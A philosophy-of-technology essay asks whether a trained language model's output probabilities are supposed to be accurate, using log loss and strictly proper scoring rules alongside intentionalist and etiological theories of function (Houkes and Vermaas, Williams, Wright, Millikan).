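# Whose function is accuracy? Designers' intentions and the functions of a trained language model

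## The question, and what log loss rewards

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers train it by running a network over an enormous body of text and adjusting the network wherever its probabilities fit the text badly. They usually measure the fit with log loss. Statisticians value log loss because only probabilities that match the real frequencies get the best score on average.

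Suppose a trained model gives a token a probability of 0.7. It is natural to think that this number is supposed to be accurate, and that something has gone wrong if the token follows such text only half the time. Perhaps the number is supposed to be accurate because the engineers wanted accurate probabilities, just as a printed timetable is supposed to be accurate because the railway wants it to be. Or perhaps training made accuracy the function of the model's outputs, much as natural selection made pumping the function of the heart, regardless of what anyone wanted. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what gives hearts and can openers their functions, and their theories imply different conclusions about the 0.7.

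### From a prompt to a penalty

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain next-token prediction with the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To do this, the network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and each layer updates those lists based on the tokens that came before. The network then produces a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If there were only two tokens, and the raw score of one exceeded the other's by 0.847, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

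The model is then penalized according to the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next in the training text. This penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0.105 nats for a probability of 0.9, 0.357 for 0.7, and 2.303 for 0.1. Engineers average these penalties over a large amount of text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average.

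On a single occasion, then, boldness can pay. If the token does occur, 0.9 costs less than 0.7. The case for log loss rests on what happens on average. Write p for the true distribution over next tokens and q for the distribution the model puts out. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and the model cannot change it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, because ln t is never more than t − 1 and equals it only at t = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for t and averaging over p shows that the negative of the divergence is at most zero, and equals zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every token. The minimum loss is therefore H(p),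 and the model reaches it only by getting every probability right.

A scoring rule is proper if no report scores better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, make the same split into entropy and divergence for scoring rules in general. For the two-outcome case, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a short calculus proof that the expected log score is a strictly concave function of the stated probability and is highest when that probability is the true one.

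If a token follows a certain kind of text 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.611 nats, all of it entropy. A forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is the divergence. The table compares log loss with two other scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the token occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The linear score is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

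| Stated probability | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the linear score, which gives more credit for more confidence in the right answer, a forecaster who knows that the frequency is 0.7 does best by stating 1. The expected score is 0.3 + 0.4q, where q is now the stated probability, so it rises until q reaches 1. With a full vocabulary, the best policy is to put all the probability on the single most frequent token. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn about scoring rules that are intuitively appealing but improper, and the linear score is one of these. Engineers who trained a network on it would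 be rewarding overconfidence, even if they intended to reward accuracy.

Brier and log loss have the same best report, but the Brier column shows equal penalties for 0.5 and 0.9, while log loss penalizes 0.9 more. Waghmare and Ziegel note that strictly proper rules in general share the same best report but can rank imperfect reports differently, even with unlimited data. No real network reaches this ideal, so the choice among strictly proper rules still determines which errors training penalizes most.

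### Why engineers use it

An engineer can choose log loss without thinking about honest probabilities, which matters for any argument that appeals to the designers' intentions. Minimizing log loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular method for estimating probability distributions, so habit would be enough to explain the choice.

There is also a computational reason to use log loss, which *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains. With a vocabulary of V tokens and texts up to T tokens long, the number of possible texts grows as V to the power T. Nobody can compute a score that depends on the whole distribution over that many texts. Log loss needs only the probability of the text that occurred, a feature known as locality, and every rule that is both proper and local is equivalent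 to the logarithmic score. Log loss can also be computed token by token, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Shao and colleagues avoided the obstacle by applying other strictly proper rules one token at a time. They replaced log loss with these rules while fine-tuning LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B to follow instructions, and reported that this change alone could substantially improve the generated text. Other strictly proper rules can therefore work in practice, and any norm of accuracy that comes with strict propriety is not unique to log loss.

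Engineers sometimes deliberately train a model toward slightly inaccurate probabilities. In label smoothing, a technique against overconfident predictions, they mix a small share of a uniform distribution into the training target. With two possible tokens, a true frequency of 0.7 and a smoothing share of 0.1, the output with the lowest expected loss is 0.68, even though the penalty is still logarithmic.

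The word "honest", which is common in this literature, comes from the origins of scoring rules in weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a forecaster has a belief and issues a report that may differ from it. As Gneiting and Raftery put it, a strictly proper rule gives her no incentive to report anything except her best judgement. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the inequality that defines strict propriety has a second use, in which the data distribution replaces the belief and a statistical model's distribution replaces the report. Honesty plays no part in this second use. It involves only two distributions and a quantity that is smallest when they match, which is all that training a language model requires.

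### Function, effect and failure

The inequality shows where expected log loss is lowest, but not that a model ought to reach that point. A marble in a bowl also has a lowest point to roll towards, but a marble that sticks halfway down has not failed at anything. So if a model that assigns probability 0.9 to a token with a frequency of 0.7 has failed, the standard it fell short of must come from something other than the inequality.

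Philosophers discuss standards of this sort in terms of function, which is what an item is supposed to do, as opposed to what it merely does. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* adds the example of a laptop fan, which cools the computer and also hums. The pumping and the cooling are functions, while the noise and the hum are only effects, even though the heart's noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope.

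A thing can also keep its function after it loses the ability to perform it. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, points out that a worn-out light bulb is still for giving light. That is why it is a bad bulb, whereas a stone that gives no light is not defective. He concedes that there are limits, since a television set that has been smashed thoroughly enough is no longer a television set. Malfunction in this sense indicates a real norm, because it requires a gap between what the thing does and what it ought to do.

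The gap takes an odd form for a probability. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.7 and another token comes up, the model hasn't necessarily failed, since that should happen three times in ten. Any failure would be a mismatch between the probability and a frequency, which no single outcome can reveal. Saying that the outputs have an accuracy function means that they are supposed to match something, so a mismatch counts as a failure. This leaves open what they are supposed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies of a text full of errors would reproduce the errors.

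Examining the network more closely would not settle whether its outputs have such a function either. De Ridder distinguishes explaining how a thing does what it does from establishing that doing this is its function. The thing's physical make-up is enough for the explanation, but it is never enough to establish the function, because the same object can do many things. An electric guitar can play licks and can also smash loudspeakers, and inspecting it reveals both capacities but not which one it is for. Similarly, a complete account of how a network arrives at 0.7 would leave open whether the 0.7 ought to match anything.

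### Four tests for a theory of function

So a theory of function has to look beyond the item, and the theories disagree about where. In *Technical Functions* (2010), the Dutch philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas approached this disagreement as engineers would, by setting four specifications for a theory before building one.

A theory of function should separate proper functions, which are few and lasting, from accidental ones that come and go. Chairs are for sitting on, though people also stand on them to change light bulbs. Similarly, someone might use a language model's probabilities to guess whether a machine wrote an essay, but an adequate theory should not count every such use as a proper function of the model.

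A theory of function should also allow for malfunction. A theory that gives an item only the functions it currently performs can't describe any item as broken, and so can't count a miscalibrated probability of 0.9 as a malfunction.

The third test requires some support for ascribing a function to an item, even if the item is broken or has the function only briefly. De Ridder gives the example of a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. However sincere the designer's intention, the result is not a spacecraft, because no arrangement of matchsticks could fly to space. By the same reasoning, a developer's announcement that a network predicts text accurately should count for little if the network cannot do so.

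Finally, a theory should assign the right functions to novel artifacts. Artiga's example is the first zipper, whose function was already to join two edges of cloth, although no zipper had done so before. Theories that base function on the history of a kind of thing have difficulty with this case. The test bears directly on AI because engineers often build the first network of a new design.

Houkes and Vermaas admit that their choice of tests is somewhat arbitrary, and they invite anyone who dislikes the list to construct another. Artiga's list overlaps with theirs and includes what he calls phantom functions, which an item has even though nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform them. An amulet's function of warding off the evil eye is an example. If a mad designer's intention isn't enough to make a matchstick structure a spacecraft, it's not obvious why a believer's intention should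 be enough to give the amulet its function.

Philosophers also disagree about which theories pass the four tests. Vermaas and Houkes had used the tests in an earlier paper to argue for a theory based on intentions. Beth Preston's reply, *Of marigold beer* (2003), argues that such theories, including theirs, fail the first test, which is to separate proper from accidental functions.

### Whose function?

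The phrase "whose function is accuracy?" combines three questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and assuming that this settles the others.

One question is about the source of the norm. Another is about its bearer, the thing that ought to be accurate and has failed if it isn't. The last is about the beneficiary, whoever is served when that thing does its job.

For a mousetrap, the answers are clearly different. The norm came from an inventor, the trap bears it, and the householder benefits. Nobody infers from the inventor's role that catching mice is the inventor's function. For a heart, on the usual biological account, the source is natural selection, the bearer is the heart, and the beneficiary is the animal. Garden roses fall between the two, and Artiga mentions them as a hard case because people have steered their evolution for centuries. Breeders' choices explain the showy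 petals, the petals belong to the rose, and the gardener gets most of the pleasure.

For a language model, each question has several possible answers. The source might be the engineers who picked log loss, the company that wanted a product, or the training process itself. The bearer might be the single output of 0.7, the arrangement of weights that produced it, or the whole model. The beneficiaries are presumably users and developers. It is much harder to say whether anything can be good for the model.

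Where a function comes from and what has it are separate questions, so the fact that people chose the loss function doesn't by itself show that accuracy is their function and not the model's. De Ridder stresses that having a function is always relational and depends on an item's history, designers, users or surroundings. If an outside source were enough to show that a function didn't belong to the thing itself, hearts would have no functions of their own either. There may be a good reason to treat makers' choices differently from natural selection here, as some philosophers think, but that claim needs an argument.

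Even if a model's outputs have an accuracy function, meaning that they are supposed to be accurate, it does not follow that the model is trying to be accurate. A thermometer's readings are supposed to match the temperature, but the thermometer does not try to do anything. An accuracy aim requires more, because the system itself must be directed at accuracy.

### The answers on offer

On intentionalist theories, an artifact's function comes from the intentions or beliefs of the people who design, make or use it. On such a theory, the 0.7 ought to be accurate because somebody designed or used the model for accurate prediction. Houkes and Vermaas list the questions this leaves open, starting with whether every user can set a function or only the engineers can. They also ask which of these people's many wishes and beliefs are relevant. For a language model, the people who might count include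 the researcher who wrote the loss function, the manager who wanted a chatbot, and the user who reads the probabilities off the screen.

Etiological theories instead define an item's function as the past effect that explains why items of its kind exist. In the standard version, the explanation is selection. For example, hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood. Goldstein and Levinstein extend this idea to language models by describing training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss. On their account, an engineer's private purpose would not determine the function.

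A third family of theories, which goes back to a 1975 theory by the philosopher Robert Cummins, defines an item's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of intentions or origins. A chatbot produces fluent text partly by drawing tokens according to the model's probabilities, so the 0.7 would have a function for as long as it contributes to that process.

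Several philosophers combine these ingredients. Houkes and Vermaas named their ICE theory after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories it draws on. It gives priority to designers' intentions, with a broad view of who counts as a designer. Artiga argues that in a paradigm case of artifact function, things of that type have been reproduced partly because they had a certain effect, and some agent with control over the item designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. Preston accepts two kinds of function, one that depends on history and one that depends on present contribution.

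An older dispute lies behind all of these, about what it takes for anything to be about something. Ink marks on a page are about Paris only because writers and readers use them that way, while a person's thought of Paris seems to be about Paris without anyone using it that way. Some philosophers think a model's outputs are like the ink marks. They could grant that the 0.7 has a function, and even that it is supposed to be accurate, and still hold that it is about something only because of people.

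## Theories that ground function in the intentions of makers and users

Intentionalists think artifacts get their functions from what people want from them, which sets a standard that an object can fall short of. Similarly, if two children are playing a game in which a marble has to reach the bottom of a bowl, a marble that sticks halfway down fails, even though the game doesn't change the marble or the bowl.

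### Why intentions look like the right place

The American philosopher John Searle took this idea further than most, applying it even to hearts. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that people assign functions according to what they value, and that functions are never part of a thing's physics. Biologists can discover that the heart pumps blood and that the pumping keeps the animal alive, but anyone who calls pumping the heart's function is adding the judgment that survival matters. If people cared above all about praising God with thumping sounds, Searle suggested, the heart's function would be to thump, and the loudest hearts would be the best.

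Kroes notes in *Theories of technical functions* (2012) that Searle allowed for facts that depend on minds to exist but that people can still get right or wrong. So for Searle, functions aren't a matter of opinion, and someone who thinks screwdrivers are for stirring soup is mistaken.

Searle's view treats a model's accuracy and a heart's pumping alike, since people would have assigned both functions. It implies that nothing has a function independently of what people value. Restricting the theory to artifacts avoids this implication and makes the theory much easier to believe.

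Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, gives the example of a car that makes orange juice by running over oranges. Cars aren't for making juice, and the obvious explanation is that nobody builds them for it. Juvshik quotes the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that the intentions of an artifact's designer or producer determine its proper function. Such a theory also easily explains how the first zipper, or the first network of a new design, can have a function, since an intention can exist before the object has any history. Preston, whose objections concern the way people reproduce artifacts, doubts that proper functions depend on intentions in any relevant sense.

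Intending to make something isn't enough to make it. Juvshik borrows a case from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which someone pushes dirt into a little pile and claims to have made a chair. That person hasn't made a chair, just as the mad designer with his matchsticks hasn't made a spacecraft.

An artifact can also lack a function because its maker didn't intend it to have one. Juvshik argues that if an artist alone in her studio makes a work that she doesn't intend to be for anything, the work has no function, although it is still an artifact. A student might similarly train a small language model just to see the program run. On an intentionalist theory, her model's 0.7 isn't supposed to match anything, even though she used the same log loss as everyone else.

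Even some philosophers who ground biological functions in natural selection ground the functions of artifacts in intentions. Karen Neander, a leading defender of the selection theory, remarked in 1991 that an artifact's function is what its designer selected it for. The designer of a language model selects log loss over other scores and selects the layout of the network. She doesn't select the weights one by one, since gradient descent sets them. But if she trains five networks and keeps the one with the lowest loss, she has selected that network for its low loss, and Neander's remark applies to it literally.

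Randall Dipert, in *Artifacts, Art Works, and Agency* (1993), added an element of communication. On his account, a stone that someone picks up to crack nuts is an instrument, and if she chips it to fit her hand, it is a tool. It becomes an artifact in the full sense only if she also intends its shape to show other people that she made it for a purpose. A network's weights fit this account poorly, because they are a very long list of numbers and nobody can tell what they are for by reading them. If a network's makers communicate its purpose, they do so through the documentation and the screen that people type into.

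### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas made communication an explicit condition in their ICE theory. The theory's central notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions in which someone handles objects to reach a goal. Putting water in the pot, filling the filter with grounds and so on, in the right order, is a use plan for making coffee. The plan is for both the percolator and the grounds.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, then state when someone is justified in ascribing a capacity to an item as its function. The ascription is always relative to a use plan, and also to an account, meaning whatever body of theory or evidence the person can appeal to. The conditions are these:

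- (I) She believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because of that capacity.
- (C) She can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account.
- (E) She has communicated the plan to other people and testified to these beliefs, or else she has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

Suppose a phone company builds a keyboard that suggests the next word. Its developers find that people tolerate at most one wrong suggestion in five, so they program the keyboard to offer a word only when a language model gives it a probability of at least 0.8. If the model gives 0.9 to a word that people type only 70% of the time, the keyboard will offer the word and be wrong three times in ten. So the plan depends on the model's probabilities matching how often people type the words.

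To satisfy condition I, a developer must believe that the model's probabilities match the frequencies and that the keyboard will please people partly because they match.

To meet condition C, the developer needs to test the network on real typing and check whether words given a probability of about 0.9 turn up about nine times in ten. Log loss is strictly proper, but that doesn't show that training got this network close to the lowest possible loss, or that people type on phones the way they write in the training text.

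Condition E rules out private functions. A researcher may believe, on good evidence, that the model's probabilities are excellent, but she can't justifiably ascribe the function until she tells someone how to use them. If she writes instructions, developers who read them can also justifiably ascribe it, because they have received a plan and her assurance that it works.

The definition requires the capacity to be "physicochemical", which suits a percolator but fits a language model awkwardly. A network's ability to match frequencies depends on how people write as well as on the machine, so if people take up new slang, the network can lose the ability without any change in its hardware or weights. The definition can probably still apply to language models, because aspirin's ability to relieve pain also depends on what human bodies are like, and Houkes and Vermaas readily discuss aspirin.

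Houkes and Vermaas use aspirin as an example of how one object can have two functions. People take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a daily lower dose to prevent blood clots. These are different plans with different goals, so they conclude that the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. By the same reasoning, a model's 0.7 could be an estimate of a frequency under the plan for using the keyboard and something else under another plan.

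It also follows that the designer may not be the person who built the thing. For Houkes and Vermaas, designing is primarily constructing and communicating a use plan, and it need not include describing a new object. The keyboard developers count as designers of the plan in which the 0.7 has to be accurate, even if they downloaded the network and never considered how it was trained.

Without some limit, an object would gain a function whenever someone found a new use for it. Houkes and Vermaas set a limit by privileging some plans for using an object over others. On their account, proper use means following a plan that has become socially established, typically because recognized designers made it and passed it on. So a screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener, even though people often open paint cans with one.

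Once the developer learns that the model is overconfident, she no longer believes that it has the capacity to match frequencies, so under the wording of condition I she can't keep ascribing that capacity as its function. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction through plans instead. Roughly, an item malfunctions when people follow the established plan for using it and don't get the intended result. They even call the notion of function redundant for this purpose. If they're right, the overconfident 0.9 counts as a failure because of its place in a plan that people made and shared.

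This theory also doesn't settle what functions a model has, because it gives conditions only for when a person is justified in ascribing a function. Kroes distinguishes describing an item as having a function from assigning it one, and notes that in their later work Houkes and Vermaas present their theory as one about descriptions. He adds that even if it were read as a theory of justified assignments, it would still need an account of what it is for an item to have a function. So an engineer could satisfy all the conditions and be justified in saying that the 0.7 is for matching a frequency, while it remained an open question what it is for the 0.7 to have that function.

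### What an engineer may want from log loss

An engineer who trains a network using log loss may want any of several things, and each would give the network's outputs a different function. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a token that follows similar text 70% of the time, whether it has failed depends on what the engineer wanted.

She may simply want a low loss on held-out text, which is text never used for training. The 0.9 adds 0.154 nats of avoidable loss. If such cases make up one token in a thousand, the average rises by about 0.00015 nats. An engineer who wants to beat last year's model by 0.01 nats has no reason to care. Given that aim, the function of the outputs is to keep the average loss low. The network as a whole fails if the average is too high, but the single 0.9 is only a small setback.

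She may instead want good probabilities, as the keyboard developers do. Then the output's function is to match the frequency, and the 0.9 has failed even if no model has a lower average loss. Only this aim straightforwardly gives the outputs the function of being accurate.

Or the engineer may want a useful product, in which case a less accurate probability can serve her better. Suppose a chatbot gets a kind of question to which the answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the network can't tell which answer is right in a given case. Suppose also that the chatbot draws its answer at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the chatbot is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. With 0.9 it is right in 66%, and with 1 in 70%. These are the expected scores under the linear rule. An engineer who counts right answers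 is in effect using that rule to judge the product, even if she trained the network with a strictly proper one. For her purposes, 0.9 is better than 0.7. If the chatbot always gives the likelier answer instead of drawing at random, 0.7 and 0.9 are equally good.

Finally, she may choose log loss because it trains well. Gradient descent changes a weight according to the slope of the loss, and loss functions differ a lot in slope when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and let q be the probability the network gave to the one that occurred. If the raw score of that token rises slightly, log loss falls at a rate of 1 − q, while the Brier score falls at a rate of 2q(1 − q)². If q is only 0.01, these rates are 0.99 and about 0.02, so log loss gives a correction about fifty times as large.

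An engineer with this reason in mind gives the loss the function of producing useful corrections. The outputs contribute to this function only by supplying the number from which the training program computes the correction. Once training stops, the program computes no more corrections, so this aim gives the outputs no further function.

She may also have no reason of her own. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, describes how a footpath lasts because people keep walking on it, although they only want to get somewhere and none of them is trying to maintain it. Log loss may persist in a similar way. Each engineer uses it because it is the default and only wants to train a model, but together they keep it the default.

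The intentionalist can still find a function for the outputs in this case, since the engineer presumably wants the model for something. But that purpose is the source of the function, and her choice of log loss adds nothing to it. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to derive an accuracy function from the mathematics of scoring rules together with the engineer's choice. On an intentionalist theory, strict propriety is useful mainly as part of the evidence that condition C requires.

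It is also not always clear whose aim matters. A researcher might want a low loss, her manager a chatbot that customers like, and an outside developer good probabilities for a keyboard. On the ICE theory, what matters is the plan that recognized designers have communicated. If a company tells people to type questions and read the answers, and never shows them a probability, then the 0.7 has no role in the plan those people were given. It may have a role in plans that the company's engineers share among themselves, but it would be strange for the accuracy of a prediction to depend on what engineers tell each other.

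### Parts that nobody understands

So far we have discussed the model's outputs, which engineers know a fair amount about. They chose the softmax step that produces the numbers, and they know which program reads them. They know much less about the internal patterns of activity that lead to the 0.7, which training produces and no engineer specified beforehand.

In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Clint Hurshman argued that the components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how these components work. Iwan Williams (2026) reports this argument and replies to it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a representation its content. The conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026)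 lists Williams's paper for 2 July.

Under the ICE conditions, an engineer who ascribes a function to a component has to believe that it has a particular capacity and that the plan works partly because of that capacity. She has no such beliefs about a pattern of activity in the fortieth layer, and may not even know that the pattern exists. So she can't satisfy condition I, and conditions C and E, which concern the justification and communication of the same beliefs, have nothing to apply to.

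Kroes points out that when an analyst takes a device apart and describes a component as functioning as a certain kind of thing, Houkes and Vermaas's theory can't reconstruct that description as relative to a use plan. Houkes and Vermaas accept that it is a different sort of ascription. This seems to matter little for ordinary machines, because an engineer usually did plan the component, but in a neural network the analyst's description may be the only one there is.

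Hurshman's conclusion matters less for the 0.7 than for the internal patterns that produced it. An engineer can have well-founded beliefs about an output, and intend it to be accurate, without knowing how the network arrives at it, just as people used willow bark for pain long before anyone understood its chemistry. But if the internal patterns have no functions, an intentionalist can't explain an inaccurate 0.9 by saying that some part of the network failed to perform its function. She can say only that the network as a whole failed to do what someone intended it to do.

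Williams thinks that people's intentions for a whole system can indirectly give its parts functions. A system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next token. If a component contributes to the system's deployment function, then whatever it does to contribute is its own deployment function, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

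Williams's example is the concrete that the ancient Romans used in the sea. It lasts unusually well in salt water because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they did want concrete that would withstand the sea. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming plates, although the only relevant intention was about the concrete as a whole.

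This is a good reply to the argument from ignorance. It would be odd if the minerals acquired their function only when modern scientists examined them, and the Romans' success didn't depend on their beliefs about minerals. People who use a chatbot to answer questions are in a similar position. They want good answers, and they neither know nor care which patterns of activity produce them.

Williams sets three requirements for the kind of function that could determine what a model's internal states represent, and argues that deployment functions meet all of them. One requirement is normativity, which means that a part can fail to do what it ought to do. On Cummins's theory, a part that stops contributing has merely changed its role. Williams argues that deployment functions do better because people's intentions set how the system ought to behave, and therefore what its parts ought to do.

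He also requires that misrepresentation be possible. A component that has the function of carrying information about something misrepresents when it doesn't carry that information, because it then fails to contribute as it should.

The third requirement is explanatory relevance, which Williams thinks deployment functions meet better than functions that come from training. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. When they explain how a part contributes, they usually care about the tasks people use the model for now. They can often ignore what training favoured, which may be different.

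That seems right about repairs. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses, the engineer needs to know what its parts are doing today. It is less obviously right about prediction, because knowing what the chatbot's training rewarded may help her a good deal in predicting how it will respond to new questions. And researchers who study what a network learned before anybody put it to use may not be looking for a deployment function.

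### Is a contribution enough for a malfunction?

The claim about normativity needs the most care, because a part can inherit a function from the system only if something determines which function the part has. For example, a certain pattern of activity in a chatbot might appear whenever a question is about medicine and make the chatbot more careful about doses. According to Williams, the pattern has the function of carrying information about whether the question is medical.

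Suppose someone asks about aspirin in unusual words, the pattern doesn't appear, and the chatbot gives a careless answer. The pattern regularly helps by tracking medical questions, but this time it failed to track one. We would naturally call this a misrepresentation, and it counts as one on this account, provided that "contributes" means "regularly contributes".

Williams's definition has more trouble with a permanent breakdown. Suppose the company compresses the network to fit on a phone, and in the compressed version the pattern never responds to medical questions. The definition gives a component its function if it contributes, and the pattern no longer does. Read literally, then, the pattern has lost its function, so it can't count as malfunctioning. Cummins's functions have the same problem. The chatbot is still supposed to answer questions well, and it is failing to, but that doesn't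 show that the pattern is the part at fault.

The obvious solution is to compare the broken part with one that works. The pattern did its job in the original network, so the compressed version has a malfunctioning copy. Roman concrete suggests the same solution. If one batch crumbles because its minerals formed no plates, they have failed by comparison with the minerals in other batches from the same recipe. This solution depends on history, or at least on a comparison with other items of the same type. Williams says that deployment functions are independent of a system's training history, which can still be true because the relevant history could be the part's record in service. But then a part's present contribution isn't enough to establish that it is malfunctioning. The part must also belong with others that contribute, or have contributed before.

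This repair doesn't cover every failure either. Suppose a new chatbot gives careless advice about doses from its first day, and no pattern in it ever tracked medical questions. The chatbot has failed, but it is hard to see how any of its parts has. If a car's brakes don't work because a worker connected the cable to the wrong lever, the engineer's drawings show what the cable was for, even though it never stopped the car. Nobody has drawings that assign medical questions to one part of a network and geography to another. Comparing the chatbot with a second network wouldn't show what its parts are for, because a network trained from a different starting point might divide the work differently.

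The requirement of contribution is also too easy to meet. Suppose a programming mistake cuts off the chatbot's answers after two sentences, and this reduces its errors because most of them came later. The mistake then contributes to answering factual questions correctly. On Williams's definition, it would have the function of cutting answers short, and fixing it would mean removing a working part. One could accept this, as one accepts the Roman minerals, but then contribution alone doesn't provide the distinction between proper and accidental functions that Houkes and Vermaas require.

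The whole system has a similar problem. It gets its deployment functions from anyone who designs, deploys or uses it, so if a fraudster uses the chatbot to write fake invoices, that becomes one of its functions, and it fails when it refuses. Williams could adopt Houkes and Vermaas's remedy of giving priority to socially established plans. He could also adopt their condition C, since otherwise a company could give a hopeless network the function of predicting earthquakes just by deploying it for that.

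With those additions, the account implies fairly clearly that the 0.7 has different functions in the keyboard and the chatbot. In the keyboard, it contributes by matching a frequency, because the developers set their threshold on the assumption that it does. In the chatbot that answers yes or no, it contributes by making the likelier answer come out more often, and a less accurate number would do that better. The two products could use identical weights, so if the phone company dropped the keyboard and kept the chatbot, the number would lose the function of being accurate without any change in the network. An intentionalist can accept this, since a bottle's function changes just as suddenly when someone turns it into a lamp. Anyone who thinks that training had already settled what the number was for will find it harder to accept.

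## Theories that ground function in a history of selection

The idea that training could settle what the 0.7 is for, regardless of how anyone later uses it, comes from biology. On Searle's view, if people valued only the heart's thumping, thumping could be its function. Etiological theorists think those people would be mistaken about the heart's function. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, and a change in what people value can't alter that history.

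### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright put the idea in a form that covers artifacts as well as organs. According to his 1973 formula, the function of X is Z if both of these are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart is there because it pumps blood, and blood circulates as a consequence of the heart's being there. Thumping is also a consequence, but the heart isn't there because it thumps, so thumping fails the first condition. A stone at the bottom of a pond is there because it sinks, but its sinking isn't a consequence of its being at the bottom, so sinking fails the second.

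The philosopher A. W. Eaton recalls two of Wright's examples in *Artifacts and Their Functions* (2020). In one, a steel belt buckle happens to stop a bullet. In the other, a nut comes loose in an engine and lodges under a screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. Both objects do something useful, but that isn't why either is there. The same is true of the programming mistake that cuts off a chatbot's answers and so reduces its errors. The mistake is there because a programmer slipped, so under the formula reducing errors isn't its function, although on Williams's definition it would be. If the engineers noticed the improvement and left the mistake in for that reason, reducing errors would become its function.

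But Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Artiga cites a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hornet's buzzing frightens a farmer so much that he doesn't kill the hornet. The buzzing continues because it frightens the farmer, and his fright is a consequence of the buzzing. By Wright's formula, frightening the farmer is the function of the buzzing, which few people would accept.

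### Copies and their competitors

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan avoided this result by requiring a history of copying. In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), she described two ways for an item to have what she calls a proper function. One way, which gives the item a direct proper function, has three parts:

- The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy.
- Those earlier items had a certain effect, partly because of the properties that the item copies.
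- The item exists because they had that effect.

A heart meets all three conditions for having pumping as its function. The hornet's buzzing isn't a copy of earlier buzzing that frightened this farmer, so frightening him isn't its function.

Copying alone is too weak a condition for having a function, as Millikan explains in *Biofunctions* (2002), because a similar description fits each stage of any cycle. Rain fills rivers, and river water evaporates and falls as rain again, so today's rain exists partly because of what earlier rain did. Millikan therefore also requires that the lineage survived because items with a certain trait had the effect and competitors without the trait didn't. The trait itself must also have made the difference. Natural selection kept hearts that thump because every heart that pumps also thumps, but the animals survived because their hearts pumped.

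Robert Cummins objected that an animal has a heart because of its genes, not because of what hearts do. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If pumping kept an ancestor alive long enough to have offspring, then pumping is part of the reason the descendant exists, and therefore part of the reason the descendant's heart exists.

An item's lineage sets the standard for its function, so the item can fall short of that standard from the start. Millikan's example is a deaf ear, which still has the function of enabling hearing. A normal item can also fail when the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed are missing. If a keyboard model's predictions have a function of this kind at all, they might fail in this way when people take up new slang.

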